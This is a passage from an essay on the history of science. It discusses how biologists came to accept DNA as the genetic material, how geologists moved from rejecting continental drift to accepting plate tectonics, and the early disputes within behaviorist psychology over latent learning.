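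### Avery's transforming substance

The first strong evidence against this assumption came from research on pneumonia. In 1928, Fred Griffith injected mice with living but harmless pneumococci, which lacked the usual outer capsule, together with dead virulent pneumococci of another type. The mice often died, and their blood contained living bacteria with the capsule of the dead type. Something from the dead cells had transformed the living ones, which passed the new capsule on to their descendants.

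Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, tried to identify the substance that transformed bacteria. They grew bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres, from which they obtained 10 to 25 milligrams of active material. *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* (1944) reported that 0.003 micrograms of it could transform bacteria, a concentration of one part in 600 million. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA did not affect it, but crude preparations that break down DNA destroyed it.

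Avery, MacLeod and McCarty also checked whether the enzyme that destroyed the active material was the same one that broke down DNA. Unheated serum from dogs and rabbits did both. Heating dog serum to 60°C stopped it from doing either, but rabbit serum had to reach 65°C. Sodium fluoride also inhibited both effects. These matches would be odd coincidences if the active material were a protein.

Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at the same institute, objected that traces of protein in the samples might have caused the transformation. In 1946, he wrote that nobody yet knew whether the agent was DNA or a nucleoprotein. The 1944 paper had acknowledged that minute amounts of another substance might have escaped detection.

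A rough calculation shows why Mirsky's objection was hard to dismiss. If 1 per cent of the smallest effective dose was protein, the dose contained 3 × 10⁻¹¹ grams of it. That is more than 300 million molecules of a medium-sized protein, which weigh about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ grams each. The chemical analysis could not have ruled this out. Avery and colleagues measured the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, which should be 1.69 in pure DNA and higher if protein is present, because protein has plenty of nitrogen and little phosphorus. Their four samples ranged from 1.58 to 1.75, and adding 1 per cent of protein would raise the ratio by only about 0.02, much less than the variation between samples. The enzyme tests were better evidence, but they excluded only proteins that those enzymes can digest.

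### Hershey and Chase's blender

In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage* (1952), Hershey and Martha Chase approached the question with T2, a phage that consists of a protein coat with DNA inside. The protein contains sulphur and the DNA contains phosphorus, so they marked one with radioactive sulphur and the other with radioactive phosphorus. They let the marked phages attach to bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to tear off whatever was still on the outside. This released 75 per cent of the sulphur but only 15 per cent of the phosphorus, and the bacteria still produced new phages. The new phages contained less than 1 per cent of the parents' sulphur and 30 per cent or more of their phosphorus. Most of the DNA had evidently entered the cells, while most of the protein had stayed outside.

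Hershey and Chase separated protein from DNA much less cleanly than Avery's group had. A quarter of the sulphur stayed with the cells, while Avery's group could find no protein in its purified material. The low figure for sulphur in the offspring supports the case for DNA, but a protein could direct the growth of new phages without becoming part of them. Hershey and Chase had not determined whether any sulphur-free material other than DNA entered the cell, and they were careful to conclude only that the DNA had "some function" in the growth of the phage. Yet Macmillan's *Data Analysis Problem*, a textbook exercise, says their experiments removed any remaining doubt that genes consist of DNA.

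### Stent's idea of a premature discovery

Gunther Stent, who joined Delbrück's group in 1948, tried to explain the difference in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He calls a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. (Premature convergence is a different idea.) In 1944, chemists accepted the tetranucleotide hypothesis, and nobody could see how such a monotonous molecule might specify a capsule. By 1950, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the bases in DNA vary from species to species, which the hypothesis did not allow. When Hershey and Chase published, biologists could therefore suppose that the order of the bases made genes differ. Stent says that their paper had an immediate and dramatic effect.

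Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a geneticist who believes the tetranucleotide hypothesis puts the odds that genes are DNA rather than protein at 1 to 100, and thinks Avery's results are 20 times as probable if genes are DNA. Her odds rise to 1 to 5, so she still favours protein. Without the hypothesis, she might have started at 1 to 4, and the same results would have raised her odds to 5 to 1 in favour of DNA. If Hershey and Chase's results are only three times as probable with DNA genes as with protein ones, her odds then rise to 15 to 1. The later experiment may get the credit because people remember what they read just before they became confident.

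This is probably part of the explanation, but Stent's account leaves out other differences between the experiments. Avery had changed one trait of one kind of bacterium. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading geneticist, had described transformation in 1941 as a way of inducing a specific mutation, and a substance can cause a mutation without being a gene. In Hershey and Chase's experiment, whatever entered the cell led to whole new viruses. Members of the phage group could also repeat Hershey and Chase's work because it used T2, and they already knew how T2 behaved.

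Stent also says the experiment inspired James Watson and Francis Crick to look for the structure of DNA, but the dates make this doubtful. According to Ciurea and colleagues, Watson and Crick reached their structure in February 1953 after 18 months of work, so they had begun about a year before Hershey and Chase's paper appeared in September 1952. They may have heard the results early, but they were already interested in DNA.

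### Whether biologists neglected Avery

Several historians reject the story that biologists overlooked Avery's 1944 paper. Stegenga counts more than 300 citations of it between 1945 and 1954. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg recalled using it throughout his teaching and thought it was so well known that people often mentioned it without a reference. Ute Deichmann argues that the citations show that scientists in several disciplines appreciated the paper immediately, and that some recognized Avery might have isolated a gene. Bearn (1985), in *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty*, calls the decade of neglect part of the lore of molecular biology.

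These findings show that scientists noticed the paper, which Stent never denied. He meant that geneticists did not seem able to do much with the result or build on it. His evidence is a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics. Only one of its 20 essayists discussed Avery's work at any length, and he doubted that the active material was pure DNA. Hermann Muller, from the fly group, wrote about the nature of the gene and mentioned neither Avery nor DNA. Stegenga also does not go as far as Deichmann, because many of the citations were non-committal and many others came from people who had worked on transformation themselves. Some leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or nucleoproteins in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

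Stent is less convincing when he says that no simple steps led from Avery's result to accepted knowledge, because one simple step was to conclude that the tetranucleotide hypothesis was wrong. Avery's group came close to this conclusion when they wrote that, if others confirmed their results, nucleic acids must have a specificity whose chemical basis was still unknown. Chargaff read the paper and switched almost his whole laboratory to studying nucleic acids. It would be more accurate to say that the result contradicted accepted knowledge, and that most people trusted that knowledge more than the result.

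According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book on the idea, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. He has a point, because nobody can check every claim. One of his examples was reports that extracts from trained animals could transfer their memories to untrained ones. Most neurophysiologists didn't check these reports, and they lost nothing by ignoring them. But Stent also describes how chemists dismissed Michael Polanyi's theory of how gases stick to solids because it conflicted with what they believed about electrical forces. The theory turned out to be right. Prematurity may explain why people ignore a result, but it doesn't help identify which ignored results are true. If Chargaff had ignored premature claims in 1944, the tetranucleotide hypothesis might have lasted longer.

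### The double helix

Watson and Crick published their structure of DNA in April 1953, relying partly on X-ray work by Rosalind Franklin, Raymond Gosling and Maurice Wilkins. Watson had been Luria's student and spent summers with the phage group. In the model, two chains wind around each other, with the bases paired on the inside. Adenine pairs only with thymine, and guanine only with cytosine. This explained another of Chargaff's findings, that DNA from every species he examined had as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine.

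The pairing also means that each chain determines the other. If one reads A-T-G-C, its partner must read T-A-C-G. The Scientist's *The Meselson-Stahl Experiment Lives On* quotes the paper's remark that the pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". The two chains separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner. The bases can come in any order along a chain, so the structure allowed for the variety genes need.

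Avery's work and Hershey and Chase's had identified DNA as the genetic substance, but neither explained how it might do what genes do. The double helix let biologists ask definite questions, such as whether the chains separate and how a sequence of bases specifies a protein. In Kuhn's terms, it gave them an exemplar. The structure suggested that cells copy DNA by separating the chains and using each as a template, but it was not yet strong evidence that they do, since they might use a different mechanism.

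### Three ways to copy a molecule

Biologists considered three schemes for how DNA is copied. In Watson and Crick's semiconservative scheme, each new molecule has one old chain and one new chain. In a conservative scheme, the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one beside it. In a dispersive scheme, old and new material are mixed along every chain. Delbrück proposed a dispersive scheme in 1954, in which the chains break and rejoin during copying, because he doubted that two long, intertwined chains could unwind.

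The schemes make different predictions about where the parent's atoms go. Explore Biology's *How DNA Replicates* recounts that Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl, at Caltech, first tried to follow the atoms in phage, using a heavy substitute for thymine, but this did not work. They then turned to *E. coli* B, the bacterium specified in the phage treaty. They grew it for 14 generations with a heavy form of nitrogen, nitrogen-15, until nearly all the nitrogen in its DNA was heavy, and then switched it abruptly to ordinary nitrogen-14. They took samples at intervals and spun the DNA for 20 hours in a solution of caesium chloride. Spinning makes the solution denser towards the outside, so DNA gathers in a band where the solution's density equals its own. Fully heavy and fully light DNA differ by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, but this was enough to produce separate bands.

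All the DNA is heavy at the start. The table lists the bands each scheme predicts. "Half-heavy" DNA lies midway between the heavy and light bands.

| Scheme | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1/2 heavy, 1/2 light | 1/4 heavy, 3/4 light |
| Semiconservative | All half-heavy | 1/2 half-heavy, 1/2 light |
| Dispersive, evenly mixed | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |

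Tracing one heavy molecule shows where the semiconservative figures come from. Its two heavy chains separate and each gets a light partner, making two half-heavy molecules. At the next copying, the two heavy and two light chains in these molecules each get a light partner, making two half-heavy molecules and two light ones. The two original heavy chains remain intact however many times the cell divides, so after n generations 2 of the 2ⁿ molecules are half-heavy.

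In *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, Meselson and Stahl (1958) found a single half-heavy band of DNA after one generation. This ruled out the conservative scheme but was equally likely under Watson and Crick's scheme and the dispersive one. After about two generations, they found half-heavy and light bands in equal amounts, as Watson and Crick's scheme predicts, and no quarter-heavy band, which an evenly mixed dispersive scheme would have produced.

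Meselson and Stahl then heated the half-heavy DNA, which separated into heavy and light pieces, each with about half the original molecular weight. The old and new material had therefore not been mixed along the same piece. They concluded that this ruled out the scheme proposed by Delbrück, who had communicated their paper to the journal.

Meselson and Stahl's experiment provided discriminating evidence that Avery's and Hershey and Chase's had not, because each proposed scheme of replication predicted a definite pattern before anyone looked. Meselson and Stahl acknowledged that they had not shown the two parts of the DNA molecule to be single chains. DNA from salmon sperm also kept its full molecular weight when heated, which meant either that its two parts held together more tightly or that bacterial DNA was more complicated than Watson and Crick supposed, though later work supported Watson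 and Crick's model.

### The first code word

The remaining question was how DNA specifies proteins, which are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid. DNA has four kinds of base, so two bases can form only 4² = 16 combinations, too few for twenty amino acids, while three can form 4³ = 64. In 1961, Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues used mutants of the phage T4 to test how many bases specify each amino acid. Adding or removing one or two bases in a gene generally destroyed its function, but three additions or three removals could restore it. This suggested that cells read the bases in threes.

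That experiment could not show which amino acid any word stood for. In the same year, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, broke open *E. coli* cells and added an artificial RNA to the extract. Cells use RNA, which has the base uracil in place of thymine, to carry a gene's sequence to where they make proteins. The artificial RNA's only base was uracil, and the extract made a chain of only one amino acid, phenylalanine. Three uracils in a row therefore stand for phenylalanine. Biologists had worked out the rest of the code by 1966.

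### Credit for the field

In 1966, members of the phage group and their friends published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a collection of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Others thought the title claimed too much. John Kendrew, who had used X-rays to determine the structure of a protein, pointed out in a 1967 review that there had also been a structural school, which studied the shapes of large molecules and had little to do with phage. Watson and Crick needed the work of both schools to find the structure of DNA.

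Lily Kay offers another account in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), arguing that the Rockefeller Foundation's money and aims shaped the field, especially at Caltech. Warren Weaver, who ran the foundation's natural sciences programme, used the name "molecular biology" in 1938 and funded the use of methods from physics and chemistry in biology. According to *Engineering and Science*, the foundation also supported Delbrück when he left Germany for Caltech in 1937. Without that support, he might never have met Ellis or Luria. But Kay also describes the programme's strong focus on proteins, so funding can explain why so many people with suitable skills and instruments were working on large molecules, though not why they settled on DNA.

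The case for biochemistry is stronger. Avery's group and Chargaff, who provided much of the early evidence that genes consist of DNA, were outside the phage group, as were Nirenberg and Matthaei, who found the first code word. Hershey and Chase belonged to the group, and Meselson and Stahl worked near Delbrück and used his group's bacterium, but Meselson and Stahl's method came from physical chemistry. The phage group deserves most of the credit for establishing a common set of viruses and training people to use them. It seems to deserve less for the conclusion about DNA, since its members knew about Avery's result for years without acting on it.

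## Continental drift and plate tectonics, 1912 to 1970

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents once formed a single landmass and have since drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this for about fifty years. Between 1966 and the early 1970s, most of them accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that carry the continents as they move. Wegener was right on the main point, but it is not obvious that the evidence geologists had would have justified agreeing with him much sooner.

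### Wegener's case

For most of the nineteenth century, geologists explained mountains by supposing that the earth shrinks as it cools. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the earth to a drying apple, whose skin wrinkles. He thought pieces of crust collapse and become ocean floor, so dry land could once have joined Africa, India and South America. In the United States, James Dwight Dana argued that continents and oceans are permanent.

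In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes lists three findings that had undermined the theory of an earth shrinking as it cooled by the early twentieth century. Folding in the Alps and the Appalachians had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, which would require an impossible amount of shrinking. Gravity measurements indicated that mountains float on denser material, a condition called isostasy, and a floating continent can't sink to become ocean floor. Physicists also discovered that radioactivity heats rocks, so the earth need not be cooling steadily.

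Fossils suggested that land had once connected the southern continents, but isostasy suggested that this land could not have sunk. Wegener resolved the conflict by proposing that the continents had once been next to each other and had since moved apart, which meant that no connecting land needed to have sunk.

He also had evidence from the coasts of South America and Africa, which fit together and have matching rock formations. Lumen Learning's *Reading* adds fossils of the plant *Glossopteris* and the mammal-like reptile *Lystrosaurus*, which are found on southern continents now separated by oceans. Rocks and fossils also showed that the climate of many places had changed greatly, as it would if continents had moved between climate zones.

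Much of this evidence did little to distinguish drift from its rivals. Climates could also have changed because the poles moved instead of the continents. In 1933, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the fossils by proposing narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, that had risen and later subsided. Oreskes calls this explanation patently ad hoc, since the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. But many geologists accepted it, and those who did no longer had reason to count the fossils as evidence for drift. The matching coasts and rocks were harder to explain without drift, though a sceptic could call them coincidences.

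### Was a missing mechanism the reason?

The usual explanation for the rejection of continental drift is that nobody could say what force moves a continent. Wegener had suggested a slight effect of the earth's rotation that pushes floating bodies away from the poles, but critics found it much too weak. In *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, Vine (1966) calls the lack of a plausible mechanism one of the main stumbling blocks throughout the controversy. Vine helped end that controversy, so his opinion deserves some weight.

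Geologists in the 1920s and early 1930s had several mechanisms for continental drift to argue about, so Oreskes says the usual explanation, that they rejected drift for lack of a mechanism, is false. Reginald Daly, at Harvard, thought continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath the continents, so small forces can move them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed convection currents, in which hot material rises under the mid-ocean ridges, drags the continents sideways and sinks again at the deep trenches. Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves travel through the earth as if it were rigid. Holmes answered that the same material can be rigid under a sudden stress and flow under a slow one. Scandinavia is still rising because its ice sheets melted, which showed that the layer below does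 give way slowly. According to Oreskes, many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, yet opposition in the United States was as strong as before.

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes attributes that opposition to American standards of practice. American geologists favoured the method of multiple working hypotheses, in which they weighed observations against several possible explanations. They thought Wegener had settled on one explanation and then looked for evidence to support it. They also followed uniformitarianism, the principle of using the present to interpret the past. They inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical animals indicate the tropics, but drift implied that a continent in the tropics might not have tropical animals.

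The other conflict was about isostasy. John Pratt had proposed that mountains stand high because their rock is less dense, and George Airy that the crust under them is thicker. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie used a version of Pratt's model in which the crust reaches the same depth everywhere, and predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's model did not allow. American geologists kept the model that had worked and rejected drift.

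Oreskes argues persuasively that a proposed mechanism was not enough to win Americans over. But nobody could observe convection inside the earth in 1930, so a geologist who knew about Holmes's mechanism could still reasonably think that drift lacked one. The objection that drift conflicted with Pratt's model was also partly a claim that drift was physically impossible, which is close to the traditional explanation. And American standards can explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans, but not why the theory had so few supporters overall. Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that only a few scientists considered drift worthy of attention, even as a working hypothesis, until the second half of the century.

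NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* gives a more ordinary reason for the American attitude. Few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere, so drift explained things they weren't studying. Geologists who worked there saw the evidence for drift themselves. In 1937 one of them, the South African Alexander du Toit, published *Our Wandering Continents*, a long survey of the evidence, but the book had little influence in North America.

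### Magnetism in old rocks

In the 1950s, two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, began measuring the magnetism of old rocks. Many rocks become magnetized in the direction of the earth's field when they form, so geophysicists can work out where the magnetic pole was at that time relative to the rock. Rocks of different ages from one continent show the pole's apparent path. A single path could result from movement of either the pole or the continent, and most geophysicists at first favored the explanation that the pole had moved.

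If only the pole had moved, rocks from North America and Europe should give the same path for it. Their paths differed consistently, and the difference disappeared if the two continents were assumed to have once been joined. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that this result convinced Runcorn of continental drift. By the late 1950s, comparisons between India and Australia also suggested that continents had moved.

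The evidence from rock magnetism distinguished drift from fixed continents much better than the fossils did, but it persuaded few geologists. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites two historians' explanations. Ursula Marvin points out that most geologists were unfamiliar with rock magnetism and could not appreciate the result. Homer LeGrand suggests that they waited because the specialists disagreed. Waiting was reasonable for geologists who could not judge the method, but it meant that the best available evidence had little effect for several years.

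### Stripes on the sea floor

In the early 1960s, the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's idea of convection. He proposed that material from the mantle, the layer below the crust, rises at the mid-ocean ridges, which are long chains of undersea mountains, and forms new sea floor. This floor moves away on both sides and eventually sinks at the trenches. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. Meanwhile, surveys of the north-eastern Pacific had found long, parallel stripes where the magnetic field was alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than expected. Ordinary differences between rocks could not easily explain these stripes.

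Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, realized that sea-floor spreading might explain the stripes. As lava cools at a ridge, it becomes magnetized in the direction of the earth's field at the time. The field sometimes reverses, so that the north and south magnetic poles change places, and rock that forms after a reversal is magnetized in the opposite direction from rock that formed before it. As new rock pushes older rock aside, the sea floor on each side of the ridge becomes a series of bands magnetized in alternating directions. At most latitudes, bands with today's direction strengthen the field measured above them, and reversed bands weaken it.

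The stripes should therefore run parallel to the ridge, and those on one side should mirror those on the other. If the sea floor spreads at a steady rate, the width of each stripe should also be proportional to the time between reversals, which other geologists had worked out by dating lava flows on land.

Vine later wrote that there was very little concrete evidence for the idea when he and Matthews published it in 1963. The stripes in the north-eastern Pacific did not seem to run parallel to any ridge. At known ridges, researchers could match only the central stripe from one crossing to the next. An aerial survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, largely resolved the second problem. It covered an area about 400 kilometres square and found stripes parallel to the ridge and roughly symmetric about it.

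### From distance to speed

Anyone who knows how far a stripe is from the ridge, and how old it is, can work out how fast the sea floor has moved. On land, the field changed from reversed to normal about 3.4 million years ago. In one model of the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, in the South Pacific, the corresponding boundary lies 153 kilometres from the centre of the ridge. The rate is therefore

153 km / 3.4 million years = 45 km per million years,

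or 4.5 centimetres a year. Both sides move away from the ridge at this speed, so they separate from each other at 9 centimetres a year. At the Reykjanes Ridge, where the rate is about 1 centimetre a year, the same boundary should lie only 34 kilometres from the centre.

Vine checked the slower rate with evidence other than the stripes. Volcanic rocks in Scotland and eastern Greenland are about 60 million years old, and he assumed they formed when the land began to split. The sea floor on each side of the Reykjanes Ridge is now about 600 kilometres wide, which gives a rate of 10 kilometres per million years, or 1 centimetre a year. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on his assumption about when the split began.

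Stripes are easy to match to the wrong reversal. In 1965, Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson compared reversal dates from rocks on land with stripes at the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island. Their list of dates lacked a brief normal period about 0.9 million years ago, later called the Jaramillo event, so they matched its stripe with a period almost 2 million years ago. This gave them a spreading rate that averaged 1.5 centimetres a year and varied erratically. With the corrected dates, the rate is 2.9 centimetres a year and much steadier. Vine admitted that he and Wilson could have predicted the Jaramillo event if they had been more confident that the rate was steady.

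The mistake also shows that if the rate could vary from stripe to stripe, the hypothesis could match almost any set of widths to any set of dates. A good test needed many stripes that fit a single rate.

### The Eltanin-19 profile

The research ship *Eltanin* provided such a test when it crossed the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge several times in 1965. In *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (1966), Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory compared a plot of the magnetic readings from one crossing, Eltanin-19, with its mirror image. The two matched in small details out to about 500 kilometres on each side of the ridge. Vine and Wilson had been able to show symmetry only to about 100 kilometres (Malinverno, *Walter Pitman, magnetic anomalies, seafloor spreading, and the geologic time scale*).

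Pitman and Heirtzler found that a constant spreading rate of 4.5 centimetres a year matched the central stripe and the four next to it to the magnetic reversals of the last 3.4 million years. If the stripes came from different kinds of rock in a fixed sea floor, there would be no reason to expect them to be symmetric, let alone to match reversal dates obtained from lava on land. The likelihood ratio in favour of spreading was therefore very large.

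Pitman and Heirtzler then assumed that the spreading rate had been constant and used the remaining stripes to date reversals back to 10 million years ago. Because these dates came from the stripes themselves, they needed a separate test. Reversals affect the whole earth, so the same sequence should appear at other ridges. They reduced the horizontal scale of their model by a factor of 4.5 and compared it with readings from the Reykjanes Ridge, in the North Atlantic. They judged the match generally good, especially on the eastern side. This was less decisive than the symmetry, partly because they had chosen three long crossings far from Iceland, whose land might distort the readings.

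They presented the profile to about 100 earth scientists in New York in 1966, according to Science News' *A WWII submarine-hunting device helped prove the theory of plate tectonics*. Two years later, *Marine Magnetic Anomalies, Geomagnetic Field Reversals, and Motions of the Ocean Floor* (Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues, 1968) summarized work that had found the same symmetric pattern in the Pacific, Atlantic and Indian oceans, and extended the dates back to about 80 million years ago. A drilling ship then bored through the sediment at several distances from the South Atlantic ridge. According to Malinverno, fossils in the oldest sediment gave ages within a few million years of those predicted from the stripes.

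### The direction of slip

Fracture zones cut across the mid-ocean ridges, and the parts of a ridge on either side are often far out of line. In 1965, Wilson suggested that the two parts had formed where they now are, although the offset looks as if a fault had broken a continuous ridge and moved them apart. He called the fault between them a transform fault and proposed that it slips because new sea floor is moving away from each part.

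A ridge that runs from north to south may be offset at a fault, with its northern part farther west than its southern part. If the fault broke the ridge and moved the northern part there, the ground north of the fault has been moving west relative to the ground south of it. If the seafloor is spreading from the ridge, the relative motion between the two parts is the opposite, because the ground just north of the fault moves east, away from the northern part, and the ground just south of it moves west, away from the southern part. Along the rest of the fault, the ground on both sides moves in the same direction, so there should be few earthquakes.

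Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, used earthquakes to find out which way faults slip. When an earthquake's first waves arrive at a recording station, the ground there first moves either away from the source or towards it. Seismologists can infer how the fault slipped from the pattern of these movements at many stations around the world. In many earlier studies, 15 to 20 per cent of the readings contradicted the inferred pattern. Sykes had records from a new worldwide network of standardized instruments, and less than 1 per cent of his readings contradicted the pattern he inferred.

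Sykes studied 17 earthquakes, ten of which had occurred on fracture zones. All ten slipped in the direction Wilson predicted, which would happen by chance only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. If faults had simply broken the ridges, none of the ten should have slipped that way. Nearly all the earthquakes on fracture zones also occurred between the two parts of the ridge, as Wilson's theory required. Two other seismologists had already analysed several of the same earthquakes, but Sykes says they apparently did not realize that those with sideways slip had occurred on fracture zones.

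The earthquake data covered only a few years and did not show what drives the spreading. But a mistake about magnetic reversals could not have produced Sykes's result, and the rival explanation's clear prediction had failed. Few other cases in this history offer such a clear comparison between rival explanations.

### How quickly opinion changed

In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that they could describe movements of the crust as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. This completed the basic theory of plate tectonics, which describes how plates move without needing to explain what moves them. That supports Oreskes's doubts about the missing mechanism. Still, Vine thought that Hess's version of convection had made drift seem feasible to many people again.

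In April 1967, only months after Pitman and Heirtzler's paper, Science News reported that geologists were split over drift. The magazine described drift as a theory "often considered amusing but rarely important" that seemed about to cause a revolution. Oreskes writes that plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s. Opinion had therefore changed in roughly five years, after changing little in the previous four decades.

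Xavier Le Pichon, a geophysicist who took part in the shift to plate tectonics, writes in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that he and his colleagues adopted the theory because it accounted so efficiently for their measurements. He says they chose the framework that best explained the observations they thought most significant and best predicted results they could check. Predictions seem to have mattered more to them than to the geneticists Brush studied, who were influenced mostly by how much the chromosome theory explained.

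Some geologists continued to reject plate tectonics. According to the geophysicist Milsom, Vladimir Beloussov dominated the field in Russia, opposed the theory and tolerated no dissent, so it is hard to know how many Russian geologists really agreed with him. Milsom also says that Oreskes has little feel for how geologists thought in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of them studied the continents, which are much more complicated than the ocean floor, and what they knew about the ocean floor did not make it seem interesting.

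### Error or fair reading?

Historians disagree about whether geologists were wrong to reject drift before 1960. Many believe the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists justified rejecting every version of the theory, but *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that they did not. Oreskes also thinks evidence was not the problem. She points out that plate tectonics has largely confirmed the evidence Wegener and du Toit presented, and that geologists now generally accept Holmes's convection as the cause of drift.

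However, evidence can be accurate without being strong enough to justify accepting a theory. Geologists in 1930 did not know that the land bridges had never existed. A geologist who knew little about fossils also had good reason to trust the palaeontologists. The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) quotes the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wrote in 1943 that almost all palaeontologists thought fossils counted against drift. He was surprised that people "admittedly without special competence" in the subject rejected this verdict.

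It seems reasonable, then, that most geologists did not accept drift before the 1950s. It was less reasonable for American geologists to dismiss it as bad science and largely stop discussing it for twenty years. The method of multiple working hypotheses should have led them to keep considering drift, particularly once contraction had failed. It is uncertain how much this delayed plate tectonics, because the decisive evidence came from surveys that the US Navy supported for military purposes and from a seismograph network that did not exist until the 1960s. The rejection is hardest to defend in the late 1950s, when measurements of rock magnetism had given geologists a good reason to reconsider it.

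## Behaviorism in psychology, 1913 to 1990

Behaviorism is the view that psychologists should study what people and animals do, not what they think and feel, because other observers can check only behavior. The American psychologist John B. Watson proposed it in 1913, and it remained influential for more than half a century. Its supporters agreed on what counts as evidence and largely on which animals to study, but they never agreed on a theory of learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, many experimental psychologists began to study memory, attention and reasoning as mental processes. By the late 1980s, few of the most-cited psychologists were behaviorists.

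### Watson's rule about evidence

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists relied on introspection, in which trained observers reported their own sensations and feelings. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, complained that this method could not settle disagreements. Some psychologists gave a visual sensation four attributes, while others added clearness or order. Watson expected psychologists to still be arguing about such questions in two hundred years if they kept using introspection. When a psychologist could not reproduce a result, colleagues said his introspection was untrained, whereas chemists would have suspected the apparatus or the chemicals.

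Watson wanted psychologists to stop referring to consciousness and to aim at predicting and controlling behaviour. He offered no new experiment, and he admitted that the many existing experiments on animal learning had contributed little to human psychology. He still had a good reason to object to reports of private sensations, because nobody could independently check them. But that isn't a reason to leave mental processes out of theories. Physicists infer things they can't see from things they can, and a psychologist might infer what someone remembers from what they do.

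Watson also had some institutional power as the editor of *Psychological Review*, which published his paper. The website Classics in the History of Psychology says he openly used the journal to force animal psychology on his traditional colleagues. In *What Happened to Behaviorism*, Roediger (2004) guesses that older psychologists thought Watson was crazy, but says that younger ones flocked to him.

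### Three theories about the same rat

Behaviorists also came to study the same few animals, mostly white rats, which ran through mazes or pressed levers, and later pigeons, which pecked at keys. According to Roediger, they assumed that all animals and all behaviors obey similar laws. Geneticists had made a similar assumption when they applied results from the fruit fly to every organism, but they knew that Mendel's ratios held in many species. Psychologists had less evidence for their assumption, and in 1950 Frank Beach warned them that they were relying too heavily on the rat.

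They disagreed about what a rat learns. Clark Hull thought that a reward strengthens a habit, a connection between a stimulus and a response, by reducing a need such as hunger. In his 1943 theory, the tendency to respond (E) is the strength of the habit (H) multiplied by the strength of the need, or drive (D):

E = H × D.

Edward Tolman thought that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what, and forms something like a map. B. F. Skinner considered theories of inner states unnecessary. He studied reinforcement, meaning any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and measured how often an animal responded under different schedules of reinforcement. All three accepted that only behaviour could decide between theories, but their experiments did not end the disagreement.

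### The latent-learning dispute

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, the third group made about as few errors as the group that had always found food. Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the maze earlier but had no reason to show it until there was food, and he called this latent learning. According to Ormrod (2008), such results cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, under which learning depends on reward.

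The result was awkward for anyone who thought that rats learn only as fast as they collect rewards, since the third group should then have improved gradually. But Hull later added a factor for incentive (K), which depends on the size of the reward:

E = H × D × K.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten days in the maze have raised H to 0.8, that D is 1, and that K is 0.2 without food and 1 with it. The rat's tendency to take the correct path then jumps from 0.16 to 0.8 as soon as it finds the food, although H has hardly changed. Hull's followers still had to explain how a habit could form without food. They suggested that leaving the maze was a small reward, which would also explain why the rats that never found food improved a little.

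Tolman's supporters could be just as flexible. In the 1940s, Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt let thirsty rats explore a maze that had water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later hungry rather than thirsty, they kept going to the side with the water, as if they had learned nothing about the food. A supporter of Tolman could reply that the rats had paid no attention to the food while they were thirsty.

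The results stayed mixed. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) compared his findings with a cognitive theory like Tolman's, a reinforcement theory like Hull's, and M. R. Denny's elicitation theory, which holds that a response is learned when a situation consistently brings it out. One of his studies fitted only elicitation theory, and another fitted every theory except the cognitive one. Jensen judged elicitation theory the most satisfactory so far. He also thanked Denny for his theoretical framework and constant help.

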